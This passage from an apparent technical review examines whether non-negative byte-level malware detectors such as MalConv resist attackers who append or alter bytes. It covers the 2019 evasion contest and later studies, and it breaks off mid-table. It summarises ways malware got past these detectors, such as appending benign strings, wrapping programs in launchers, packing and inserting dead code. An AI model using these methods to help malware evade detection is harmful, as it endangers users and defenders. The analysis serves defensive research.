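So neither the response nor the gate can fall, but their product can. A negative bias $b_k$ can make the response negative, and a larger gate value then makes the product more negative. For example, if the response stays at −0.2 while the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product falls from −0.10 to −0.18. If no other window gives that filter more than −0.18, the filter's pooled value falls by the same amount.

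Either of two small changes to the network prevents this. The first is requiring $b_k \ge 0$, so that the response is never negative. The second is applying ReLU to the response before multiplying it by the gate, which allows $b_k$ to have any sign. With either change, replacing padding with real bytes can't lower any filter's value in any window, even if the attacker fills the file up to the limit. The gate's bias $c_k$ can have any sign in both cases.

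A simpler repair is to exclude every window that contains padding from pooling. Appended bytes can then add windows to the pool but never change one already in it. This repair does not constrain the embedding, filters or gates, so it may preserve some of the accuracy that MalConv+ loses. However, the network ignores up to 499 bytes at the end of each file.

Windows of 512 bytes would avoid most mixed windows. Sections typically occupy multiples of 512 bytes on disk, so a file without trailing bytes usually ends where a window ends.

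Padding should also depend only on the file itself. Raff and colleagues' code groups files of similar size during training to reduce padding. If a deployed detector padded each file to the length of the longest one in its group, the same file could get different scores in different groups, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Bytes have no order

Kargarnovin and colleagues object that the embedding prevents MalConv from being monotone, regardless of the signs of its weights. Their own detector counts how often a program uses certain functions and strings. A higher count means the program contains more of something, which is not true of a higher byte value.

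The objection is correct when an attacker replaces existing bytes. Reordering the byte values wouldn't help, because their order may be different for each of the 8 numbers in the embedding.

We can also describe each position in a file with 257 yes-or-no features, one for each byte value and one for padding. Exactly one of them is "yes". An additive adversary may only change a "no" to a "yes", but replacing a byte always changes a "yes" to a "no" as well.

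In this description, a ban on negative weights doesn't restrict a filter at all. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), a paper on explaining the predictions of neural networks, points out that if a group of inputs always has the same total, a constant added to all their weights can be offset in the bias. Suppose a filter has a bias of 0 and gives a weight of −1 to one byte value, 2 to another and 0 to the rest. Adding 1 to every weight and lowering the bias to −1 changes the weights to 0, 3 and 1 but leaves the filter's output the same for every byte. MalConv's 8-number table makes the filters less flexible than this, but the sign of a weight on a byte is just as uninformative.

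Replacing bytes is a practical attack on ordinary networks. Suciu and colleagues changed bytes only in the unused gaps between sections. Changing an average of 1,117 bytes per file let 28% of the malicious files evade the network they had trained on 12.5 million files. With about 1,000 changed bytes the rate was 27%, compared with about 20% when they appended the same number. They think the gaps work better because the surrounding bytes already belong to a pattern that the filters recognise, so the attacker doesn't have to build a whole window. These networks had no constraint on their weights, so the figures don't show how often the attack would work on MalConv+, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to fail.

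The objection doesn't apply when an attacker adds whole windows, so the embedding alone can't explain how appended bytes lower a score. Another factor must also contribute, such as a mixed window, a changed header or a second output.

### Insertions move everything after them

The proof doesn't support Fleshman and colleagues' claim that their approach "should still work" if the attacker inserts content between functions instead of at the end of the file.

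*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* explains that MalConv was meant to recognise a pattern anywhere in a file. But its 500-byte windows don't overlap, so it does this exactly only when a pattern moves by a multiple of 500 bytes. If an attacker inserts 512 bytes near the beginning of a file, everything after the insertion moves by one window plus 12 bytes. A 20-byte pattern that filled the last 20 places of a window is then split, with 8 bytes at the end of one window and 12 at the start of the next. Even a pattern that stays within one window is multiplied by different weights, because a filter has separate weights for each of its 500 places.

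The filter's response may therefore rise or fall. If its maximum drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the score drops from 0.60 to 0.45, as in the padding example. Non-negative weights after pooling can't prevent this, because the file has lost an old window as well as gained new ones. When bytes are added in blocks of 512, the original alignment returns only after 125 blocks, or 64,000 bytes.

An insertion between functions also changes existing bytes, because the attacker has to correct the references to every function that moves, and those references are scattered through the program. The resulting file has new, shifted and some altered content, and the proof covers only the new content.

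The claim is more nearly true for the n-gram detector in the same paper. That detector has no windows, so moving a run of six bytes doesn't affect it. A single insertion can break only the five runs that span the insertion point, plus any runs that contain a corrected address.

For MalConv+, the guarantee covers an insertion if it starts exactly between two windows, has a length that is a multiple of 500 bytes, requires no corrections elsewhere in the file and pushes no bytes beyond the part of the file the network reads. An attacker has no reason to respect these limits. Windows of 512 bytes would preserve the alignment when someone inserts a whole section of typical size, but not when the insertion falls between two functions, which can start almost anywhere. A filter that examined every possible starting position would not depend on alignment, but it would have to process 500 times as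 many windows.

### Content beyond the input limit

An insertion can also push content past the limit on what the network reads. Suppose a 2,000,000-byte file gains 150,000 bytes near the beginning. The insertion is exactly 300 windows long, so the original windows stay aligned. But the file is now 2,150,000 bytes long, and the network no longer reads the last 50,000 bytes, or 100 windows. Any filter whose maximum came from one of those windows loses that maximum.

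Bytes added at the end can't do this, because the new bytes themselves fall outside the limit. The guarantee still holds for a very long file, but it protects only evidence that was within the limit to begin with. Raff and colleagues call the non-negative defence only moderately effective because malicious content beyond the limit has no effect on the score. In the collection they used, 14.2% of files were longer than 2 MB. In the malicious files that Suciu and colleagues examined, 79% of the evidence that MalConv selected lay in the first half-megabyte, and the rest lay later in the file.

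Raff and colleagues removed the limit on file length by reducing the memory needed to train MalConv. Only the highest response of each filter affects the result, so their method reads the file in pieces, records where each filter's highest response occurred, and stores details only for those places. This reduced memory use from 128 GB to 1.1 GB and the time for one pass through the training data from 21.5 hours to 70 minutes. They could then train on complete files of up to 271 MB.

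Reading whole files made almost no difference to ordinary accuracy, which was 91.3% with the limit and 91.1% without it, but it does benefit security. Raff and colleagues say that reading whole files makes the non-negative defence more effective. They are right about the effect of removing the limit, although their experiments used networks without the non-negative constraint.

A small flaw in the method prevents an exact guarantee. After finding the winning stretches of a file, the method joins them into a shorter sequence and runs the network on that. A window may then cover the end of one stretch and the start of another, so a filter may respond to a pattern that doesn't exist in the file. Appended bytes could change which stretches are adjacent, removing the false pattern and its contribution to the score. Raff and colleagues say they have never seen this happen, and they describe a slower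 version that handles each stretch separately. A guarantee for every possible file requires the slower version.

The same paper introduces a network that raised accuracy from 91.1% to 93.3% but breaks the proof more seriously. One part of it reads the whole file and produces a summary, which the network uses to reduce its responses to some stretches of the file. In one malicious file, the summary made the network respond less to harmless file handling and more to internet functions and suspicious web addresses. But appended bytes can change the summary, and so can reduce the network's responses to content that the attacker never touched.

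Non-negative weights could in principle fix this too. The summary acts through a gate, much like the one in MalConv. If all responses, summary values and weights were non-negative, and the summary could only rise as the file grew, appended bytes could open the gate further but never close it. Such a network could still learn that encryption is more suspicious in a program that also handles the user's files, because that rule only adds suspicion, but it could not learn to ignore encryption when it finds signs of a reputable program.

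### The conditions and how to test them

An attacker who appends any number of bytes to a file and changes nothing else cannot lower its score if all of the following conditions hold.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| There is one output, with malware as the positive class. If there are two, no input has a larger weight in the benign output than in the malware output. | With two outputs, subtract the benign weights from the malware weights. No result should be negative. |
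| After pooling, no weight or batch normalisation scale is negative, and no activation function falls as its input rises. | Find the smallest weight and scale in the finished network, and check each activation function. |
| A filter's response to a window depends only on that window, and pooling keeps the maximum. | Change one window of a file. The responses to all other windows should stay the same. |
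| Pooling ignores windows that contain padding, or padding has a zero row, the embedding, filters and gates have no negative weights, and responses are never negative before the gate. | Add between 1 and 500 bytes to short files, then enough to fill the input. No logit should fall. |
| The network reads the whole file, or always the same number of bytes from its beginning. | Add bytes to a file that is already over the limit. The logit should not change. |
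| Every existing byte keeps its value and its position. | Compare the altered file with the original, up to the original's length. |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a network with a negative weight is still safe if the weight belongs to a unit that never becomes active.

Adding a section violates the last condition because it changes the headers. The section's content still can't lower the score if the other conditions hold, but the header changes can. A defender can measure this risk by scoring each file with only its headers changed.

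The tests should compare logits, because a drop may not show in a score that has been rounded to 1.0. Testers should also inspect the weights rather than rely on adding random bytes. Random bytes can reveal a problem with padding, as they did for the six files that evaded MalConv+. They are much less likely to reveal a second output that counts benign evidence, since they never fooled even the ordinary networks that Suciu and colleagues tested.

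## How have non-negative byte-level detectors been evaded?

Most of the public evidence of evasion comes from one network. In 2019 the security company Endgame released a "Non-negative MalConv" with its weights for a contest, and contestants got all 50 of the contest's malicious files past it. The model has the same name as the defence that Fleshman and colleagues proposed, but it probably had two outputs, one for malware and one for benign programs, which would let benign content lower the malware score.

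### The 2019 competition

Endgame organised the contest with MRG Effitas, which tests antivirus products, and VMRay, which makes a sandbox for running suspicious programs in isolation and recording what they do. They announced it in August 2019 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Earlier that year, according to ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*, someone had gotten well-known ransomware past a commercial machine-learning product by appending strings from gaming software. In their announcement, Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the organisers say the contest is unrelated to that incident and argue that defenders benefit from learning which changes attackers can make.

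Contestants received 50 working malicious files and three detectors: ordinary MalConv, the competition model, and a set of decision trees that uses EMBER's features. Endgame had trained all three on the 2018 edition of EMBER. Contestants had the detectors' code and weights, so this was a white-box test. They earned a point each time a detector classified an altered file as benign, for a maximum of 150. An altered file counted only if it was no larger than 5 MB and left the same traces in the sandbox as the original.

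According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, about 70 people registered for the contest and 11 of them evaded at least one detector. William Fleshman, the first author of the 2018 paper on non-negative networks, won, reaching 150 points on 28 August. Another contestant reached the same score a few hours later. According to CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack*, Fleshman added text at the end of the files or inside them. Adding whole sections was less reliable because it stopped some of the malicious programs from working.

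For about three weeks, the scoring system rejected some working files and accepted some broken ones. A few contestants believed they had a perfect score until the organisers corrected their scores days later. The organisers checked Fleshman's files before declaring him the winner, but the number of people who scored is weak evidence of how hard the detectors were to fool.

Jakub Debski, the chief product officer of the antivirus company ESET, ran the two networks on the programs installed on his computer and picked a few that both rated as clearly benign. When he appended these to the malicious files, both networks classified the files as benign. Only one file in his first submission passed the behaviour check, and he assumed that his changes had broken the others. The organisers then admitted technical problems, and his submissions went on to earn 141 points. He later reached 150 points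 by appending benign files several times over, but lost that score when the organisers reset the contest.

Debski compared his method to adding pictures of sheep to a picture of a wolf until a classifier labels the whole picture as sheep. A non-negative network should not be vulnerable to this, because it counts only evidence of malware.

### Which changes worked

Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019), whose team came second in the contest, give the fullest account of it in *Shallow Security*. They tried several kinds of changes separately before combining them.

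The team appended increasing amounts of random data to files, up to the contest's size limit. Ordinary MalConv missed the most files, followed by the competition model and then the decision trees. The effect was strongest when they added more than 1 MB.

Strings taken from benign programs worked better. With 10,000 or more of them, all three detectors, including the decision trees, missed many files. Such strings shouldn't help malware evade a network that ignores benign evidence.

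The team replaced version numbers, checksums and other header values with those of a benign program, which got only six files past the detectors. This is a weak test because they copied the values instead of searching for ones that worked.

Packing malware with a popular packer made it more likely to be detected, because the decision trees treated almost anything packed with it as malicious. Using a less common packer and appending data evaded all three detectors, but some of the malware no longer ran properly afterwards.

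The team earned all 150 points by wrapping each malicious program in a new, ordinary-looking program that started it at run time. They then appended strings and other data from Windows' own files. The wrapped files were generally at least twice as large as the originals. Debski had considered something similar but decided that the rules forbade it.

In one example, the competition model first rated a file as malware with 75.09% confidence. After the team wrapped the malware and appended data from a core Windows file, the model rated it as benign with 98.65% confidence, higher than the 73.32% it had given the Windows file.

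If a network has the guarantee, joining two files in whole windows can't produce a lower malware score than either file had alone. The example doesn't test this cleanly, because the team had put the malicious program inside a wrapper and used only extracts from the Windows file. The drop in score could have come from the wrapper, the appended data, or both.

The wrapped files also fooled some commercial products. The team submitted all 50 originals and their wrapped versions to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. In every case, fewer products detected the wrapped version, and for one file the detection rate fell by almost half. MRG Effitas found that appending data alone rarely fools these products, because they also search for known malicious code, which is still in the file.

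### How good a detector was the competition model?

Endgame had adjusted the thresholds so that each detector would flag all 50 files. Elastic warns that this gave both networks false positive rates above 50%, while the decision trees' rate stayed below 0.5%. None of the three detectors was meant for real use.

Ceschin and colleagues measured false alarms on a clean installation of Windows. In a separate test of packing, they ran the detectors on malware from a public collection. The table shows the share of files each detector flagged in each test.

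| Files | MalConv | Competition model | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 Windows programs (benign) | 71.2% | 87.7% | 0% |
| 2,422 Windows libraries (benign) | 56.4% | 80.6% | 0% |
| Unpacked malware | 65.4% | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| The same malware after packing | 67.4% | 56.4% | 88.1% |

Ceschin and colleagues conclude that the networks are biased towards calling files malicious. The competition model's problem looks worse than bias, because it flagged 88% of Windows' own programs but only 55% of the unpacked malware. In an equal mix of the two, only 38% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model may be more useful on other kinds of benign programs. Still, a successful attack on it is weak evidence that the same attack would work on a detector that a company might install.

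A low threshold makes evasion harder because the attacker has to push the score down further. But a threshold set low enough to detect all 50 files leaves some of them only just above it. In Ceschin and colleagues' results, the competition model's confidence was below 60% for half of the original files and above 90% for only three, compared with 30 for ordinary MalConv.

Borderline scores can't fully explain the evasions, because the altered files ended up far below the threshold. The competition model classified 46 of the 50 as benign with more than 90% confidence. A typical file's malware score fell from about 60% to 1.6%, a drop of about 4.5 in the logit. A small loss of padding, as Fleshman and colleagues suspected in their six files, could push a borderline file below the threshold but would hardly cause a drop that large.

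The 2020 contest set stricter requirements for detectors, which could have a false positive rate of at most 1% and miss at most 10% of malware, according to a blog post by Ceschin's research group, SECRET (2020). Neither of the 2019 networks would have qualified, and contestants attacked three other detectors.

### Did the competition model have the guarantee?

The competition's non-negative model probably didn't end in a single sigmoid output. Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the notes that accompany the released models, gives the training loss as PyTorch's cross-entropy loss, which expects one output per class and applies a softmax to them. A network with a single sigmoid output would normally use a different loss. Ceschin and colleagues also describe MalConv as ending in a softmax output for each class, and the competition model as identical except for its non-negative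 weights.

A network with two outputs can still count some features as evidence that a file is benign, even if none of its weights is negative. The weights are public, so anyone could check whether this happens by comparing the two outputs' weights.

The model's behaviour also supports this. Debski appended whole benign files and got benign verdicts, although he had also packed the malicious files, which may have contributed. The competition model gave 20 of Ceschin and colleagues' 50 altered files exactly the same score, 98.41% benign, and gave another ten a score of 98.65%. The malicious programs inside these files came from many families, so the wrapper and the appended data must have supplied nearly all the pooled values that determined the scores.

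This is easy to explain if the network had two outputs, because the appended data could have activated the filters more strongly than the malware did and raised the benign output more than the malware output. In a network with one output, stronger responses could only have raised the malware score. The wrapper might have weakened the evidence by moving each malicious program relative to the network's windows, but it would be surprising if that erased it in 30 different files.

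Similar scores could also help defenders catch this attack. SECRET notes that files with the same wrapper and appended strings resemble one another, so a defender could look for groups of near-identical files. An attacker could respond by varying the wrapper.

### Later attacks that append bytes

Kargarnovin and colleagues cited three studies, including *Shallow Security*, when they wrote that non-negative MalConv was still vulnerable to appended bytes. Of the other two, *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is more informative because it compares different kinds of appended bytes on the same networks.

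The attacker couldn't see the network's weights or its score, only whether it called a file malicious. The researchers trained a language model on 4,329 benign programs from a Windows installation to generate similar bytes. They appended its output to more than 6,000 malicious files that the networks had already detected. For comparison, they also appended random bytes, sections copied from benign files, and benign bytes chosen using the network's score. In every case, they limited the appended content to 40% of the original file's size.

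| Appended content | Evasion rate, MalConv | Evasion rate, non-negative model |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 12.29% | 0.67% |
| Sections from benign files | 39.43% | 96.04% |
| Benign bytes chosen by score | 69.54% | 95.45% |
| Generated bytes | 73.24% | 99.97% |

The difference between the first two rows is strong evidence that this non-negative model lacked the guarantee. Appending random bytes or benign sections replaces padding and leaves the headers and the rest of the program unchanged. If losing padding explained the evasion, random bytes should have helped too, but they got fewer than 1% of files past the model. The benign sections therefore worked because of their content. The proof rules out this effect for new windows, and the one window that mixes old and new bytes is too small a part of the file to plausibly explain a 96% evasion rate.

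It is less certain which network Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked. They describe a model trained on two million files with an AUC of 95.3%, which matches MalConv+ in the 2018 paper. But they say that their targets were publicly available and that the non-negative one had featured in the 2019 contest, which suggests they used the competition model and took its description from the 2018 paper. If they had used the original MalConv+, it would be hard to explain why Fleshman and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded on only 0.6% of files.

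Benign content was far more effective against the non-negative model than against ordinary MalConv. If the target was the competition model, one likely reason is that it was less confident about malicious files, as it was for the contest's 50 files, so a slight rise in the benign output would be enough to change the verdict.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also counted the files that fooled three networks at once: MalConv, the non-negative model, and a deeper network designed at the antivirus company Avast. Sections from benign files fooled the non-negative model 96% of the time, but fooled all three networks only 8.5% of the time. Generated bytes fooled all three 38.8% of the time. Running several detectors together therefore helped, although it would also combine their false alarms.

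In *Malware Makeover*, the third study that Kargarnovin and colleagues cite, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) attacked three neural networks and often achieved evasion rates near 100%. Their method also evaded some commercial antivirus products, with a success rate of up to 85%. It replaces instructions that the program uses with equivalent ones rather than appending bytes, so the study can't show that a correctly built non-negative network is vulnerable to appended bytes. Such a network has no guarantee against replaced instructions.

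### Changing the source code

Kargarnovin and colleagues also attacked a non-negative MalConv that they had trained themselves. They argued that real attackers have the source code of their malware and don't need to limit themselves to editing the compiled file. They therefore inserted harmless code into the source of a malicious program and recompiled it. The inserted code called functions and contained strings that are common in benign programs, but it never ran because it sat behind conditions that are never true.

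The non-negative network missed 99.92% of the 2,000 altered versions made in this way, compared with 92.85% for ordinary MalConv. Adding other altered versions to ordinary MalConv's training data reduced its miss rate to 64.35%.

The result is consistent with the proof, because compiling a changed program alters bytes throughout the file and moves functions to new positions. Kargarnovin and colleagues suggest that many of the byte sequences the non-negative network relied on were gone. A network that can only use evidence of malice will classify a file as benign once that evidence is missing, so the constraint may have made the network easier to evade.

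All 2,000 versions came from the source code of one program, so the 99.92% can't be taken as the attack's success rate on malware in general. If the network had only a few pieces of evidence against that program, the same changes could have removed them in nearly every version. The test still shows that a correctly built network could fail completely on some malware, because neither a single output nor a repaired padding token would protect it against this attack.

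Their own detector, which analyses the calls between functions, caught all 2,000 versions with non-negative weights but only 40% without them. The constraint worked on this detector because the inserted code added to its features without removing any. On raw bytes, the same insertion also destroyed existing content.

### Changes to headers, positions and sections

Researchers have tested most other kinds of change only on ordinary MalConv. Nobody seems to have published a test of header rewriting, content shifting or benign section injection on a non-negative byte-level network known to have a single output and handle padding soundly. For these attacks, we can only work out what the proof would cover.

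The proof doesn't cover changes to existing bytes, so a correctly built network might or might not resist the attack that rewrites the DOS header, which fooled ordinary MalConv on 52 of 60 files. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* points out that an expert could easily replace a suspicious DOS header with a normal one. If the detector did this to every file before the network processed it, both in training and in use, an attacker would gain nothing by rewriting those bytes. This wouldn't work for header values that Windows needs.

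Demetrio and colleagues' content-shifting attacks, which move part of the program to insert bytes, worked well against ordinary networks. A correctly built non-negative network has no guarantee against them unless the program's bytes keep their positions within the network's windows. Even then, the attacker could benefit from changing the headers and any window that the insertion splits.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), the attacker could add ten sections of benign content to each malicious file, guided by the detector's score. This reduced ordinary MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 26.2%. A correctly built non-negative network should resist most of this attack, because the content of new sections can't lower its score if they fill new windows and don't move anything else. The attacker might still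 gain something from the header changes that new sections require.

The closest experiment on MalConv+ is from 2018, when Fleshman and colleagues added a single section filled with bytes chosen by gradients. The evasion rate of 0.6% is encouraging. It would be useful to repeat the test with sections from benign programs, then score each file again with random bytes in their place. If both versions evaded detection equally often, the benign content would have made no difference, so the cause would have to be the headers, the padding or the position of existing content.

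Packing or wrapping a file can hide or move the malicious content that a non-negative network needs to detect, so the network is not guaranteed to resist either technique. Ceschin and colleagues earned their points by packing or wrapping files and then appending benign data. Against a correctly built non-negative network, appending that data in whole windows could not have lowered a file's score any further.

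It is hard to say how many of the 50 files would then have evaded detection. In the packing test, the competition model flagged 54.8% of malware before packing and 56.4% after it, so packing alone didn't help the attacker on average, though it may have made some individual files easier to hide. Ceschin and colleagues don't report results for wrapped files without appended data, so we can't tell how much of their success depended on the wrapper.

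The evidence is better for detectors that use features instead of raw bytes. *More Is Never Less* tested Android detectors with five families of attack, and in some of them the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The attacks transplanted working pieces of benign apps into malicious ones, but this never caused a monotone detector to miss a malicious app. These detectors use an unordered set of features, so an attacker has no windows to shift or padding to replace. The experiments excluded attacks that remove or obscure existing features, which a non-negative byte-level network isn't guaranteed to resist either.

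## Do other program representations or other defences do better?

Against attackers who only add content, the constraint works better on features than on raw bytes, as the tests on Android apps showed.

*More Is Never Less* also tests whether the less accurate monotone detectors hold up better under attack. The researchers retrained the detectors every month, adding labels for the 400 new apps whose classification was least certain. Without an attack, the best ordinary detector had an F1 score of 48.1% and its monotone version 38.4%. The researchers then altered every malicious app with a white-box attack and let the altered apps into the retraining. The ordinary detector adapted to some extent but still fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% when the attacker also made the apps look benign enough to escape labelling. The monotone detector stayed at 38.4%. In this test, the constraint lowered the F1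 score by about ten points without an attack and raised it by about two to eight points under attack.

### Mal2GCN, a detector that reads function calls

Kargarnovin and colleagues tried the constraint on Windows programs. Their detector, Mal2GCN, starts with a disassembler, which translates machine code back into readable instructions and finds the program's functions. Each function becomes a point in a graph, and a link joins two functions if one calls the other. Each function also gets 1,000 counts of how often it calls each of 500 system functions and refers to each of 500 strings.

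Two graph layers mix each function's counts with those of the functions linked to it. If $H$ has one row of numbers per function, a layer computes

$$H' = \max(0,\; S H W), \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

$W$ contains the learned weights. $S_{ij}$ is zero unless functions $i$ and $j$ are linked or are the same function, and $d_i$ is one more than the number of functions linked to $i$. The detector then averages the rows over all functions, and a small network with one sigmoid output turns the average into a score.

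Appended bytes have no effect on Mal2GCN even without the non-negative weight constraint, because no function refers to them. The constraint is meant to defend against attackers who add code. It lowered Mal2GCN's accuracy from 97.44% to 96.41%, a much smaller drop than MalConv's 4.5 points on the same files. However, the share of malware that Mal2GCN missed rose from 2.8% to 4.9%.

The researchers tested Mal2GCN and MalConv on the same 2,000 altered versions of one malicious program, a tool that disguises other malware. The table shows the share each detector caught. For the middle column, they had added other altered versions to the training data.

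| Detector | Ordinary | Trained on altered versions | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 7.15% | 35.65% | 0.08% |
| Mal2GCN | 40.05% | 75.20% | 100% |

The 100% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that has the guarantee and flags the original must also flag every version that only raises the counts. Two thousand successes therefore provide little more evidence than one. The other detectors' failures are more informative, since the inserted code differed from version to version.

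The choice of representation accounts for part of the improvement. Ordinary MalConv missed every version once the inserted lines reached half the length of the original source, while ordinary Mal2GCN did so only once they exceeded five times the original length.

Constraining only the graph layers gave 98.85%. Constraining only the final network gave 8.55%, worse than no constraint. *More Is Never Less* reports a similar result for an Android network with non-negative weights only in its output layer. The white-box attack still evaded it every time, and the network's F1 score fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

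### Does averaging undo the guarantee?

Kargarnovin and colleagues argue that Mal2GCN is monotone because averaging, like ReLU and the sigmoid, never falls as its inputs rise. Their argument holds for a fixed set of functions and links, but an attacker who can edit the source can also add functions and calls, which changes both the average and the numbers $d_i$.

Suppose a program has two functions, A and B, and A calls B. A has a count of 1 for something suspicious and B has a count of 0. Both have $d = 2$, so with a weight of 1 the layer gives each $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 2} = 0.5$, and the average is 0.5. The attacker now adds two harmless functions and makes A call them, which raises A's $d$ to 4 and lowers its value to 0.25. The other three functions each get $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4} \approx 0.35$. The average falls to 0.33, although no count in the original program has changed.

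Taking the maximum over functions instead of the average would not be enough, because the maximum also falls, from 0.5 to 0.35. The layers would also have to stop dividing by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. With plain sums in the layers and a maximum at the end, new functions and calls could only raise the score. Nobody knows how much accuracy this would lose. Kargarnovin's group tried sums, maxima and averages for the last step, and averages did best on their validation files.

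The 2,000 altered versions don't test this weakness, because the inserted code sat inside existing functions and called system functions.

Mal2GCN also depends on the disassembler. Packing hides a program's functions, and malware can decrypt its strings or look up system functions only at run time. Kargarnovin and colleagues suggest running each program in an emulator for a limited number of instructions to recover the missing calls. Ponte and colleagues left graph-based detectors out of their comparison because so many programs are packed or obscured that a disassembler's output can be incomplete or misleading.

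### What all robust detectors have in common

Gimenez and colleagues approach the problem from the attacker's side. Let $M$ be the set of changes that an attacker can make, and write $P \le_M P'$ if those changes can turn program $P$ into $P'$. A detector computes features $\phi(P)$ and a score $f(\phi(P))$, and flags the program if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. It is robust if, whenever $P \le_M P'$,

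$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

The detector is robust if $f$ is monotone and no change in $M$ can lower any feature. Conversely, every robust detector is equivalent to a preprocessing step whose outputs the attacker can't lower, followed by a monotone function.

Their proof uses the detector's score as the output of the preprocessing. This needs a small correction, because a robust detector's score may fall, for example from 0.9 to 0.8, as long as it stays above the threshold. Using the verdict instead, 1 for malware and 0 for benign, fixes the problem.

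Adding bytes to a file can lower many common features, so a monotone function of them doesn't guarantee that additions won't lower the malware score. EMBER's features, for example, include histograms, which record the share of a file that each byte value makes up. An attacker can't easily remove bytes from a program but can lower the share of any value by adding others.

Gimenez and colleagues therefore compared EMBER's features with 40 that they had picked because an attacker without the source code can hardly reduce them, such as the number of sections and of imported functions. They also built ERDALT, a network that learns suitable features from examples of attacks. For each example, it takes the difference $\delta$ between the features of the altered file and those of the original. Its first layer, $L$, is a weighted sum without a bias, and training pushes it towards $L(\delta) \ge 0$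 for every example. The layers above are monotone. If an attacker combines several changes, then

$$L(\phi(P')) - L(\phi(P)) = L(\delta_1) + L(\delta_2) + \dots + L(\delta_n) \ge 0$$

so the score can't fall. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one system function with a call to an equivalent one. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. The first layer can learn to add the two counts together, and the replacement then has no effect.

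The argument requires a change to alter the features by the same amount in every program, which is true of counts but not of histograms. If a file contains no zero bytes, appending 1,000 of them raises their share to 50% in a 1,000-byte file but only 0.1% in a million-byte file. ERDALT also learns only from the attacks in its examples, so its robustness is empirical.

The group ran eight attacks, each for up to a minute, on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The last column shows the share of files for which every attack failed.

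| Detector | Features | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER, without those that attacks had lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

On EMBER's features, the monotone network was less robust than the ordinary one. On the 40 chosen features, the monotone network lost 21 points of AUC, and the ordinary network resisted the same attacks without any constraint. In both cases, the choice of features mattered more than the monotonicity constraint.

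ERDALT did better than either network on EMBER's features, but a simpler method beat it on both measures. This method drops every feature whose value fell in any of 1,033 example attacks and trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on the rest. The random forest isn't monotone, so it has no guarantee. The test attacks came from the same toolkit as the examples, so the method's 100% score isn't evidence about new kinds of attack.

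### What this implies for raw bytes

The theorem helps show which attacks a byte-level network could ever resist. For appended windows, MalConv's pooled values already provide the preprocessing the theorem requires.

Overwriting is different because an attacker can undo it. If one change turns $P$ into $P'$ and another turns it back, a robust detector must give both programs the same verdict. Its verdict therefore can't depend on bytes that an attacker can set freely, such as most of the DOS header. Whatever its weights, the network must either ignore those bytes or have them reset to a standard value first.

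Packing is the hardest case. If a packer hides a program's contents well enough, a static detector can't tell packed malware from packed benign software. A detector that flags the malware when it is unpacked must also flag it when it is packed, so it must flag the packed benign software too. The only ways to avoid this are to unpack the file or run it.

### Voting over pieces or altered copies

Certified smoothing can guarantee that a small change to a file won't alter its classification, without restricting the weights. A smoothed detector classifies many partial or altered versions of the file and takes a majority vote. A small change can affect only some of the votes, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.

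Saha and colleagues split the input into separate pieces of $w$ bytes and trained a copy of MalConv for each. A patch of $p$ consecutive bytes can touch at most $\Delta = \lceil p/w \rceil + 1$ pieces. Each vote that changes sides reduces the margin by two, so the verdict "malware" is certain to survive if

$$n_M > n_B + 2\Delta$$

where $n_M$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of votes for "malware" and "benign". Their network reads 250,000 bytes, which makes 25 pieces of 10,000. Against a patch of 20,000 bytes, $\Delta$ is 3, and a certificate takes at least 16 of the 25 votes.

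Smaller pieces let the detector certify more files. For a 20,000-byte patch, it correctly classified and certified 62.3% of files with 10,000-byte pieces and 36.0% with 50,000-byte pieces. With only four pieces, it could not certify any file, because even a unanimous vote leaves too small a margin.

These figures come from the detector's training files, and its results on other files were worse. Patches of 1% of a file's size evaded the version with 10,000-byte pieces 59.0% of the time, compared with 94.3% for ordinary MalConv. A patch that small can't change the verdict on a certified file, so at most 41% of the attacked files were certified, compared with 76.4% of the malicious training files.

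The certificate also fails if the attacker can append as many bytes as they like. A malicious file of 50,000 bytes fills five of the 25 pieces, and an attacker who fills the other 20 controls the majority. Voting counts a benign piece as evidence that the file is benign, which non-negative weights were meant to prevent.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* also uses separate pieces, and extends the certificate from overwritten bytes to padding and injected content. A file has a limited number of pieces, so the detector can classify all of them and compute the vote exactly.

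Other methods use random changes, so their certificates hold only with a chosen statistical confidence. *RS-Del* (2023) takes a vote over copies of a file with random bytes deleted. For MalConv, its certificates cover up to about 128 replaced, deleted or inserted bytes anywhere in the file. This is enough for the attack that rewrites up to 58 bytes of the DOS header, which the non-negative guarantee does not cover. The smallest appended payloads, at about 500 bytes, exceed this limit.

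*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to EMBER's 2,381 features. The method divides the features into groups of about 50, sets a random fifth of the groups to zero, adds noise to some of the remaining values, and takes a vote over 50 such copies. The certificate covers feature changes up to a certain size. It doesn't set a limit on how many bytes an attacker may change, and appending enough bytes can change a histogram substantially.

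| Defence | Changes that the guarantee covers | Limit on their size |
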